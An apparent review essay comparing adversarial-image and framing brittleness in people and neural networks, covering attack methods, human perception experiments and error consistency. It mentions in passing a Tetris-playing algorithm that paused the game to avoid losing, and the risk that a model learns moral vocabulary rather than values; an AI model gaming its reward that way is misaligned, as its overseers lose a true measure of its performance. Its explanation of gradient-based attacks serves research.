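# Human susceptibility to adversarial images and moral framing, and what it implies about shortcut arguments against humanlike concepts in AI

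## The argument from brittleness and the human comparison

Brittleness means changing a judgment when only something irrelevant to it has changed. Researchers find it in both machines and people. The best-known machine cases come from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, large assemblies of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Such a network may label a photograph of a school bus correctly, then label it an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) opens with this case.

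The human case comes from moral psychology. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side-track, where it would kill one. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) cites an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) in which people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than when it was worded in terms of killing the one. Everyone knew that five would live and one would die. The wording shifted how many people agreed, but it did not flip every answer.

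When a network labels an adversarial image of a bus an ostrich, some people infer that it has no concept of a bus, or at least not ours. The trolley finding has also started a dispute, but that dispute is about whether people's moral intuitions are justified, and both sides assume that people have moral concepts. If the same sort of failure counts against the machine's concepts but not the person's, something besides the failure must account for the difference.

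### Terms

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, found by optimization and meant to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In one much-reproduced example, a perturbation changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon", although it alters no pixel by as much as the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Elsayed and colleagues note that the definition does not require the change to be invisible or the classifier's answer to disagree with human judgment. If it required disagreement with human judgment, nobody could make an adversarial image for a person, and the question of whether people are vulnerable would be settled before any experiment.

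The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make. Often it limits the change to each pixel value on the 0 to 255 intensity scale. With a budget of 2, a value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. Other experimenters limit the change over the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). One kind of limit can't be converted into the other. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 2 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 776, and changing just ten values by 245 each, nearly the full range, gives almost the same norm.

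A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but is not what the concept is about, so relying on it fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. It also describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to tell which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

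A *humanlike concept* is a way of sorting cases that gives the same verdicts as the human concept and extends to new cases in the same way, whatever the mechanism behind it. A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why the definition must include extension to new cases. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters moved the shapes about, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to go by position, whereas people would have gone by shape.

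A humanlike concept can be wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible instance valid or invalid. It holds that the interpretations people actually arrive at, including the mistaken ones, form a small, structured set. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get haikus wrong in one predictable way, and that error is humanlike. People can also understand concepts that are not humanlike. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves "alien concepts" for those that a model uses and people could never understand, which excludes sorting by corner because anybody can understand it.

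### How an attack finds its perturbation

A classifier turns an image into a list of probabilities, one per label, and a slight change to any pixel changes those probabilities slightly. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, say "ostrich". Calculus gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the probability of "ostrich", and these directions together are called the gradient. The attacker moves all the pixels a small step that way, pulls back any that exceed the budget, recomputes the gradient for the altered image, and repeats until "ostrich" is the most probable label. Formally, the search minimises −log P(ostrich | image) within the budget, so it is called gradient descent. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the standard procedure. Training a network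 uses the same calculus but adjusts the network's settings instead of the images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small steps suffice largely because their effects add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 and shifts of 0.004 (about 1/255), it rises by 6. Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum, because the shifts mostly cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already measured this difference in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a small network that read handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread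 every digit, while random noise five times as large made it misread 5% of them.

A perturbation computed on one network often works on others, so an attacker does not need access to the target. Transfer rates varied widely in the digit experiments. Between two networks of similar build, the altered digits transferred 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while the rate reached 87.1% between two simple linear classifiers. Attackers later did better by optimizing against several networks together. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks, allowed large perturbations, and succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two held-out networks. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the similarity of what networks learn. If two networks compute nearly the same function, a perturbation aligned with the weights of one is roughly aligned with the weights of the other.

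### The argument and the reply

The argument from brittleness has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The system's verdict changes under an irrelevant change to the input.
2. Anything that had the humanlike concept would not change its verdict under such a change.
3. So the system lacks the humanlike concept.

Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this argument in 2014, when they wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores were "not learning the true underlying concepts" and had built a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only from the usual viewpoint. Mancoridis and colleagues applied the image to language models. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, the models still failed on 40% of the requests to produce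 an example and 40% of the requests to edit one, and in sorting examples they made a little over half as many errors as they would have by guessing. The argument is that no person who could give the definition would fail like that, so the models don't understand the concepts as humans do. The second premise, about people, is built into the framework, in which a correct definition counts as proof that a person has understood.

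Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, drew attention to this hidden step. People who conclude from a language model's uneven performance that it is "merely" matching patterns assume that human performance is not uneven in the same way. The human comparison is evidence against that assumption. People have the human concept if anything does, so if their verdicts change when irrelevant details change, the second premise is false as it stands. How strong this objection is depends on which of three claims the evidence supports.

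The weakest claim is that people are brittle at all. To establish it, an experimenter randomly assigns people to versions of a case that differ only in something irrelevant, and finds a reliable difference in their answers. The trolley study did this, as did experiments in which altered images swayed people who saw them for a fraction of a second. Since the premise says "anything", one sound result refutes it in its strict form. Even a shift of two people in a hundred would be enough, but so small a shift would not help defend a network that changes its label nearly every time.

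The claim that people are *as brittle* as a given model is about rates. It starts to matter once a defender of the argument retreats to a milder premise that lets a humanlike concept waver occasionally. Testing the claim requires a human baseline, a measure of how often people change their verdicts on the same test or a comparable one, under changes of the same size and in fair viewing conditions. Such baselines are easy to leave out. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models go wrong over set membership, lists human experiments as future work because without them one cannot tell whether some of the brittleness is peculiar to models. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the newest models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had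 to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. People might find each question easy and still slip somewhere in the same run of repeats and variants, so we would need to know how often they do before judging whether the models are worse.

The most demanding claim is that people are brittle *in the same places* as models. Veerabadran and colleagues observe that even if every classifier, human or artificial, must have some adversarial examples, they need not be the same ones. Testing the claim therefore requires recording, for each item, whether people and the model get it wrong and in what direction. Studdiford and Lupyan did this for everyday reasoning, with 142 people and 46 language models. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, both often miss that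 it gets colder. Across the categories of question, human accuracy and the answers of the best-fitting model, gemma-4-12b, correlated at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, since it averages over many questions and comes from the best of 46 models. On single questions the agreement was moderate. The human errors don't seem to be due to carelessness, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their errors when they were asked the same question again.

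The study also distinguishes how often a model errs from where it errs. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for gemma-4-12b. Yet gemma-4-12b's answers followed the human pattern more closely than those of the two more accurate models. Of the three claims, only the claim that a model errs in the same places as people counts in favour of a humanlike concept, while the other two can at most block an argument against one.

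### From blind spots to shortcuts

This research goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labeled every altered image in one set "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples and regarded them as blind spots in the networks.

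Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were detecting real patterns in the images. They defined a feature as any function from an image to a number, such as a measure of furriness. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the right label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. They argued that ordinary image collections contain many useful features that are not robust and that people do not notice.

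For their test, they took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes, perturbed each one until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then recorded that label as the true one. To a person the new collection looks simply mislabelled, and if the perturbations were meaningless, a new network could learn nothing useful from it. Yet a network trained only on this collection scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures when the wrong labels were random. A network still scored 43.7% when all the pictures in a class were given the same wrong label, so that the features a person can see consistently pointed to the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%.

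This casts doubt on the word "irrelevant" in the first premise, because the features an attacker changes do predict the label in the data, even though they are irrelevant by human standards. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features to sort images if they could see them. Perhaps they would, but this makes less difference to the conclusion than one might expect, since a network that sorts by patterns people cannot see is not sorting as people do, even if nothing is wrong with it.

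In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues classed adversarial examples, at least in part, as a form of shortcut learning, alongside the cow and X-ray cases. They applied the term to animals and people as well. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were going by the smell of the paint, and students pass multiple-choice exams by rote. They also warn against the "same strategy assumption", which is inferring that a system works the way humans do because it performs at a human level. The warning applies equally to failures, because a person and a network may misidentify the same picture for different reasons.

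Later work makes some of the unnoticed features described by Ilyas and colleagues look less foreign. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these features are entangled with patterns people do recognise, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging perturbations from several networks brought out shapes a person can name, such as a frog. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks in one network's settings that there is no reason to expect people to share.

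The weakness persists. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, as highly vulnerable to small perturbations, and in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Dankworth, Mächtle and Eisenbarth (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, present a method for reducing it that uses human concepts. They write rules in human terms, such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign", search for inputs on which the network breaks a rule, and retrain it on those inputs. This kept the robustness that ordinary retraining on adversarial examples gives and removed more of the network's misleading associations.

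### Why it matters for human values

Some people hope that a model trained on enough human writing and judgments will acquire human values. For that, its notions of cruelty and fairness would have to extend to new cases as people's do, and the stars and moons example shows how this can fail. Shape and position both fitted the training pictures, so the network could not determine from the data which rule its makers intended. Moral data may be ambiguous in the same way. A model could learn what people count as cruel, or it could learn the words they usually use to report cruelty, and both would give the same answers on familiar cases. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers use any predictive signal, and that robust and interpretable models will need human priors built explicitly into their training. Rewarding good behaviour does not remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues mention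 a Tetris-playing algorithm that learned to pause the game to avoid losing.

Rewording a moral case can change people's verdicts as well as a model's. Brittleness under rewording therefore can't show on its own whether a model has learned a value or has taken a shortcut by learning only the vocabulary that goes with it. The test is informative only if the same rewordings have been tried on people, so that we know which ones change human verdicts and by how much.

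## How far adversarial images sway human viewers

Experimenters cannot compute a gradient through a human brain, so they perturb pictures to fool artificial networks and then test whether the effect transfers to people. If people's answers shift toward the label the experimenters chose, the perturbation has transferred. If the answers do not shift, people may be robust, or the networks may have been a poor guide to human vision. The rates at which people are fooled in these experiments are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker with a better model of the brain could achieve.

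### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test in 2018, using three pairs of familiar categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each picture, they computed a separate perturbation to make ten networks classify it as the other member of its pair. They placed a simulated retina in front of every network, a layer that blurs the image more strongly further from the centre of gaze. Human eyesight falls off in the same way, so the layer kept the attack from relying on fine detail at the edges that people would never see. Each pixel could change by at most 32 intensity levels, about an eighth of the full range. Such changes are visible on a screen, but the experimenters judged that a person with time to look would still name the original animal or vegetable.

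Thirty-eight people took part, and each did between 140 and 950 trials. On each trial, the person looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), and then saw ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 ms each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the processing of the picture after it disappears. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

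The short exposure made the test sensitive. People with time to look rarely mistake a cat for a dog, so a slight push toward "dog" would not show up in their answers. Elsayed and colleagues also hoped the short exposure would make the comparison with networks fairer. Their networks pass signals in one direction only, whereas the visual cortex has many feedback connections, and a brief masked picture leaves little time for feedback. This second reason now looks weaker. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined which individual pictures are hard for people and for networks. If Klein and colleagues are right that the differences arise early, cutting off the later stages may not make people much more like networks.

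People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones, including 29 of the 35 people in the cat and dog sessions. Any clutter laid over a picture might cause errors when people see it for only 63 ms, so the experimenters added a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture as the original, but it no longer lines up with what is in the picture. The upright perturbations usually fooled the two held-out networks, but the flipped ones changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

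Upright perturbations caused more human errors than flipped ones, so clutter can't be the whole explanation. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001 for both), and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Veerabadran and colleagues later republished the same data as the first experiment in their own paper, and put the average increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points (Cohen's d = 0.66). Because both papers report the same brief-exposure experiment, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

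The flipped control does not rule out that a perturbation meant to turn a cat into a dog might work just by making the cat harder to recognize, for instance by breaking up the outline of its ears, without adding anything that looks like a dog. Someone who can no longer make out a cat and has only two buttons will press "dog" more often. Turned upside down, the same perturbation would miss the ears and obscure the cat less, so the control would not detect this effect.

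Elsayed and colleagues also included trials on which neither answer was correct. They took a picture from some other category, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it toward either "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40, and asked people which of the two they had seen. Damage to the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, so people would have chosen the targeted one half the time if the direction of the perturbation had no effect. People chose it more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, and most often when the choice was between spider and snake. They also answered faster in the groups where the bias was stronger, which suggests that the perturbation made them more confident rather than merely confusing them.

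The trials with no correct option are the better evidence of the two because they show that the perturbation pushed people toward a particular answer. The experimenters noticed that the attack had weakened some edges, strengthened others, changed textures, and used dark areas of the pictures, where a small change is easier to see. The human eye can detect all of these changes. Four of the six people who saw one altered picture of a spider called it a snake.

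It is unclear from the experiment why the effect seemed to occur only when people were rushed. People with more time may be robust because they can check a first impression against the rest of the picture. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that could not be found using these ten networks.

### Pairs of pictures with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues saw two further weaknesses in the brief-exposure experiment. Its perturbations of up to 32 levels were much larger than those normally used to attack networks, and they might simply have covered the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. To check, the researchers gave the cat and dog task to 50 people online without a time limit. Participants still misnamed 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so covered features may explain some of the original effect.

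Experiments 2 to 4 used a different task. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named object or animal. For example, they might be asked which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. The obvious content is the same in both versions and can't decide the answer, so a small influence can be detected even without time pressure. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The three experiments differed in which two versions they compared, and had 389, 396 and 389 participants. Each participant answered 96 of these questions and eight easy ones that checked whether they were paying attention.

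In Experiment 2, the picture already showed the category in question. One version of a cat picture had a perturbation that made networks more confident of "cat", and the other had one that made them less confident. The question is natural and needs no third category. But the perturbation that raises a network's confidence might sharpen the picture, and its opposite might blur it. It would then be unsurprising that people chose the clearer picture of a cat.

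Experiment 3 controlled for the statistics of the perturbation. It used two versions of a picture of something other than a cat. One had a perturbation toward "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Both versions therefore contained the same amount and kind of noise, so those alone can't explain people's choices. However, noise can be easier to see in one position than in another, and people might have picked whichever version looked more distorted. A separate test found that the targeted pictures did look more distorted, but that people didn't base their choices on this.

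In Experiment 4, both versions of each image were perturbed toward a target class. For example, one picture of an omelette might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always chose the sharper picture, or the more distorted one, would choose the same picture under both questions and score 50% overall. People's choices changed with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted. However, it is odd to ask which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and people may have understood the question in different ways.

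Each design leaves open an alternative explanation that another rules out, and all three gave the same result. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the targeted picture on about 54% of trials in Experiment 2 and about 56% in Experiments 3 and 4. The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2 levels (Cohen's d of about 0.2). Pictures that swayed a network more also tended to sway people more, although the rank correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

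In Experiment 4 by Veerabadran and colleagues, people chose the targeted picture on 52% of trials when the perturbation was 2 levels. Given the same kind of choice, a network that they had not used to make the pictures chose the targeted one on 85.3% of trials. Chance was 50% for both.

The network was roughly 18 times as susceptible as people were, if we assume that the perturbation determines the answer on a share *s* of trials and the other answers are random guesses. The targeted picture is then chosen on *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of trials, so people's score of 52% means that *s* is 4%, and the network's score of 85.3% means that it is about 71%. Inattention can't explain much of this difference. If people were as susceptible as the network, they would have had to ignore the pictures on about 94% of trials to score so low, and the attention checks would have removed most of them from the study.

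So people are far less brittle to these perturbations than ordinary networks, if they are brittle at all. Google DeepMind (2024), summarising the work for a general audience, notes that people still see the original class clearly, whereas machines no longer identify it. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures altered by 16 levels and asked what was in them, people made few errors.

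The paper suggests several reasons for the gap. Networks learn from less varied data than people do, they usually learn only to classify, they have at best an implicit representation of three-dimensional objects, and most lack feedback connections. In other studies, changing one or another of these made networks more robust. If these explanations are right, much of the gap comes from how researchers build and train today's classifiers, and it may narrow.

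A fifth experiment investigated why the perturbations affect people by comparing convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, with self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of the image to one another directly. Both kinds produced perturbations that biased people. When 396 people compared the two at a budget of 16, they chose the self-attention version as closer to the target category on roughly 60% of trials. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. The visual cortex has nothing like the global operations of a self-attention network, so the shared sensitivity probably doesn't come from a shared design. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up. The perturbations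 also worked without the simulated retina used in 2018.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Much larger effects appeared when experimenters changed the networks that guided the attack. In adversarial training, a network is attacked throughout its training and taught to label the perturbed pictures correctly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard type of network, with three adversarially trained versions of it. They used each network to perturb pictures from nine categories, including dogs, frogs, crabs and insects. They designed some perturbations only to drive the network away from the correct category, and others to push it toward a specific one of the other eight.

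This study limited the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The largest limit of main interest was 30. Two unrelated photographs in the collection lie about 130 apart, and people can still recognise a picture after random noise with a norm of up to about 30 is added. A perturbation of norm 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture would change each value by about 20 of the 255 intensity levels. By this rough measure, these perturbations are closer to the 32 levels used in 2018 than to the 2 levels used in the paired experiments.

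The experimenters recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 ms without a mask, and people then chose one of the nine categories at their own pace. To allow for careless answers, the experimenters mixed in plain blue circles and triangles, measured how often each person got those wrong, and used that error rate to correct the person's other scores.

Perturbations from the ordinary network barely changed people's answers, even at a budget of 30. With perturbations from the best of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending a real picture of the target category into the original within the same budget had no effect, so the choice of changes within the budget matters a great deal.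 The attack also worked on pictures collected from the internet and social media (55%) and on pure noise (70%).

Images made to attack a network that is harder to fool probably sway people more because of the features that network uses. An attacker can most easily change an ordinary network's answer by altering the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, which people don't notice. Adversarial training makes a network rely on these patterns less, so an attacker has to alter the larger structures that people also use. This would also explain why mild adversarial training gave much weaker results.

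The attack had full access to the network that guided it but not to anyone's brain, so for a fairer comparison Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second network that the attack had no access to. It was of the same type but trained from a different random start. People needed about twice as much perturbation as this second network to change their answers equally often. This gap is much smaller than the one at 2 levels, although the two comparisons use different measures and so aren't exactly comparable. The network was also less fragile than an ordinary one. People are thus fairly close to a hardened network in how much perturbation it takes to change their answers, even though the two still disagree about many other pictures, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

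Haste does not seem to explain these results, since viewing times between 100 and 800 ms made little difference in follow-up experiments. The study does not establish whether a small perturbation of this kind exists for every picture, or whether different people are vulnerable to the same ones. A picture needed answers from only two people to be included in the analysis, so the results are better evidence about average rates than about any single picture.

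### Perturbations aimed at neurons

Other researchers have measured brain cells directly, so they don't have to interpret anyone's answers. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Yuan, Xiao and Livingstone trained a model to predict the responses of face-selective neurons there, then used it to alter pictures such as human faces until the predicted responses matched those to another category. Veerabadran and colleagues report that people and monkeys both responded to the pictures as predicted. They add that the alterations were not subtle and that a viewer could have guessed how other viewers would answer.

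Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked for small perturbations that would change the activity of individual sites in this region. The sites were about as sensitive as units in the deep layers of adversarially trained networks. This finding went against the common belief that biological vision sets the standard of robustness, and it helped lead Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo to expect large effects in people.

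A successor study, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), tested how precisely such perturbations can change neural activity in three macaques with implanted electrodes. On the first day, the researchers measured how about ten sites responded to thousands of natural pictures. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses and used it to compute perturbations for new pictures. On the second day, they showed the monkeys both the clean and the perturbed versions. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second across the clean pictures, but averaged 514 for pictures perturbed to target it, while the neighbouring sites changed little. The perturbed pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the experimenters.

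The effects were weaker than the network had predicted, so the network is still an imperfect model of the monkey's brain. More importantly, the study did not test what the monkeys saw or how they would have behaved, so it does not show that their perception is as fragile as their neurons. Later stages of the brain may filter out the change, and the paper raises the possibility that many different states of these neurons go with the same percept. Or a suitable behavioural test might have revealed an effect, as the paired pictures did in people.

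According to the conference paper *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a network can predict neurons' responses to natural pictures very well and still be poor at producing pictures that control those responses. An earlier conference paper, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used control to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and later work by the same group found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control. This fits the results in people. It also means that we learn rather little about how robust people are when an attack guided by an ordinary network fails.

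### What counts as fooling a viewer

If an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat and a person says "dog", it is unclear whether the person was fooled or the picture became a picture of a dog. By contrast, many people would guess that 91 is a prime number, and they would be wrong, because it is 7 times 13. Elsayed and colleagues also use prime numbers to make this contrast, and point out that no similar fact determines what an altered picture shows. The original photograph recorded a real cat, but the altered one probably doesn't correspond to a photograph of any ordinary scene.

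They gave each altered picture the label people had given the clean one, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. They defend this assumption by appealing to viewers with no time limit, who generally still see a cat in an altered picture of a cat. By that standard, a hurried viewer who says "dog" has made a mistake. This seems reasonable, since we correct our own first glances by looking longer.

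But if careful viewers decide what a picture shows, an attacker can never fool careful viewers as a group. If everyone looks for a full minute and still says "dog", the picture counts as a dog and nobody has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues kept this circularity out of their definition of an adversarial example, but it returns for viewers with no time limit. Individuals can still be wrong, because they can disagree with the majority, as some people in the untimed cat and dog test presumably did. Elsayed and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

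The problem matters most for the largest human effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original picture's label. Their perturbations worked about equally well at 100 ms and at 800 ms, which is long enough for a fairly good look. If people still gave the new label after unlimited viewing, their answers would be correct under the 2018 rule, and the 90% figure would no longer measure human error. It would show that pictures of quite different things can be surprisingly close together, at a distance of 30 when 130 is typical. We can't tell which interpretation is right without data on unlimited viewing.

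A small demonstration from 2024 raises the same problem at a budget common in attacks on networks. Fort's (2025) *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* mainly defends a classifier that combines predictions from its own layers at several image resolutions. Other researchers had reported an attack that reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Fort found that their program measured each round of changes from the already altered picture rather than the original, so a budget of 8 levels could grow to as many as 160. With the limit properly enforced, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the attacked pictures correctly.

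Among the successful attacks that remained, one changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road", and another from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, most people chose the same new labels as the classifier. Benchmarks count such cases as failures by the classifier, on the assumption that a change of 8 levels never alters what a person sees. Fort argues that they should not count as plain successes for the attacker, since the perturbation may have changed the features that people and the model both use.

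This is a weak experiment. It used only two pictures, chosen because they made the point, and the note reports neither vote counts nor a comparison with the clean versions. The short list of answers may also have contributed to the result. The labels come from a collection of images only 32 pixels square, which give viewers little detail to use. Still, two clear cases are enough to show that the benchmark's assumption is not always true.

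Whichever rule one adopts, pictures like these can't count against the model alone, because the viewers and the classifier are both wrong if the original label stands, and neither is wrong if careful viewers set the label. The argument from brittleness depends on pictures that a model relabels and careful people do not, such as the school bus relabeled as an ostrich. There are plenty of those, as the 85.3% figure indicates, but a benchmark that counts every change of label as a failure mixes the two kinds and makes the model look worse than the human comparison warrants.

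The paired pictures avoid the problem of the true label because neither choice contradicts what the picture obviously shows, but for the same reason they don't quite show people being fooled. If a perturbation toward "cat" contains patterns that really do go with cats, a person who finds that omelette slightly more cat-like may be right. The experiments show that people are sensitive to something that networks are also sensitive to. Calling this brittleness means also claiming that the patterns have no bearing on how cat-like a picture is, which is hard to defend when people are asked about resemblance and not about what the picture shows.

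Another approach is to compare one viewer with others. Reznik and colleagues recall neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own blind spots, which stay hidden because it is so difficult to target one person's vision directly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is a step toward such targeting. The experimenters made pictures that lie on the border between two categories for a network, such as bird and monkey or frog and turtle, and collected people's answers. They then adjusted models to individual viewers and used them to make more pictures intended to steer those viewers' answers. With this method, other people's answers can serve as the standard for judging whether a viewer was fooled, so no time limit is needed. But people also took longer over the pictures they disagreed about most, which suggests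 that many of these pictures are ambiguous. A clear case of fooling would be a picture that one person confidently mislabels after a long look, while nearly everyone else sees what it shows.

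## Whether people and networks make the same visual mistakes

People and networks can both be brittle without having much in common. Suppose two children take a quiz about animals and each gets one question in ten wrong. If one calls a bat a bird and the other calls a spider an insect, we learn little about how they think from their equal scores. If both call a whale a fish, we suspect that both sort animals by where they live. We could not have learned this from their correct answers, because sorting by habitat and sorting by gills give the same answer for cod, herring and sharks. A mistake can show which rule someone is following because it occurs where the rules give different answers.

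Similarly, the brittleness of people and networks suggests a shared concept only if both misjudge the same pictures, and preferably in the same direction.

### Agreement beyond luck

Two observers who are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are *m* and *p* and they err independently, they agree on a share *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) of the pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out that two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree 90.5% of the time by luck alone. The usual measure of shared errors, called error consistency, corrects for this:

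κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

A κ of 0 means that the observers share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces the underlying idea of comparing observers trial by trial, instead of by overall accuracy, to psychophysics in the 1960s.

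People do not reach a κ of 1 with each other, so the agreement between people serves as a ceiling for the agreement between a network and a person. In one test with silhouettes in *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ averaged 0.489 over 45 pairs of people and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A network that scored 0.45 there would be almost as close to a typical person as another person is. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a network can exceed this ceiling, because it can fall midway between two people and agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. It adds that κ necessarily shrinks toward 0 as a network's accuracy nears 100%. κ also ignores what the wrong answers were, so if a person calls a distorted bear a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing.

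Networks and people make some of the same mistakes on distorted pictures, even when nobody has chosen the pictures to fool a particular network. *LAION-C* (2025) found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 when comparing networks with people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people shared more errors with each other than with almost any network. When experimenters do choose pictures to fool a particular network, the results depend heavily on which pictures and which possible answers they pick.

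### Guessing the network's label

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce nonsense images that a network labelled with near certainty. It labelled a pattern of red lines a baseball and a golden blob a bagel. The researchers described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested this claim in eight experiments with about 1,600 people, reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019).

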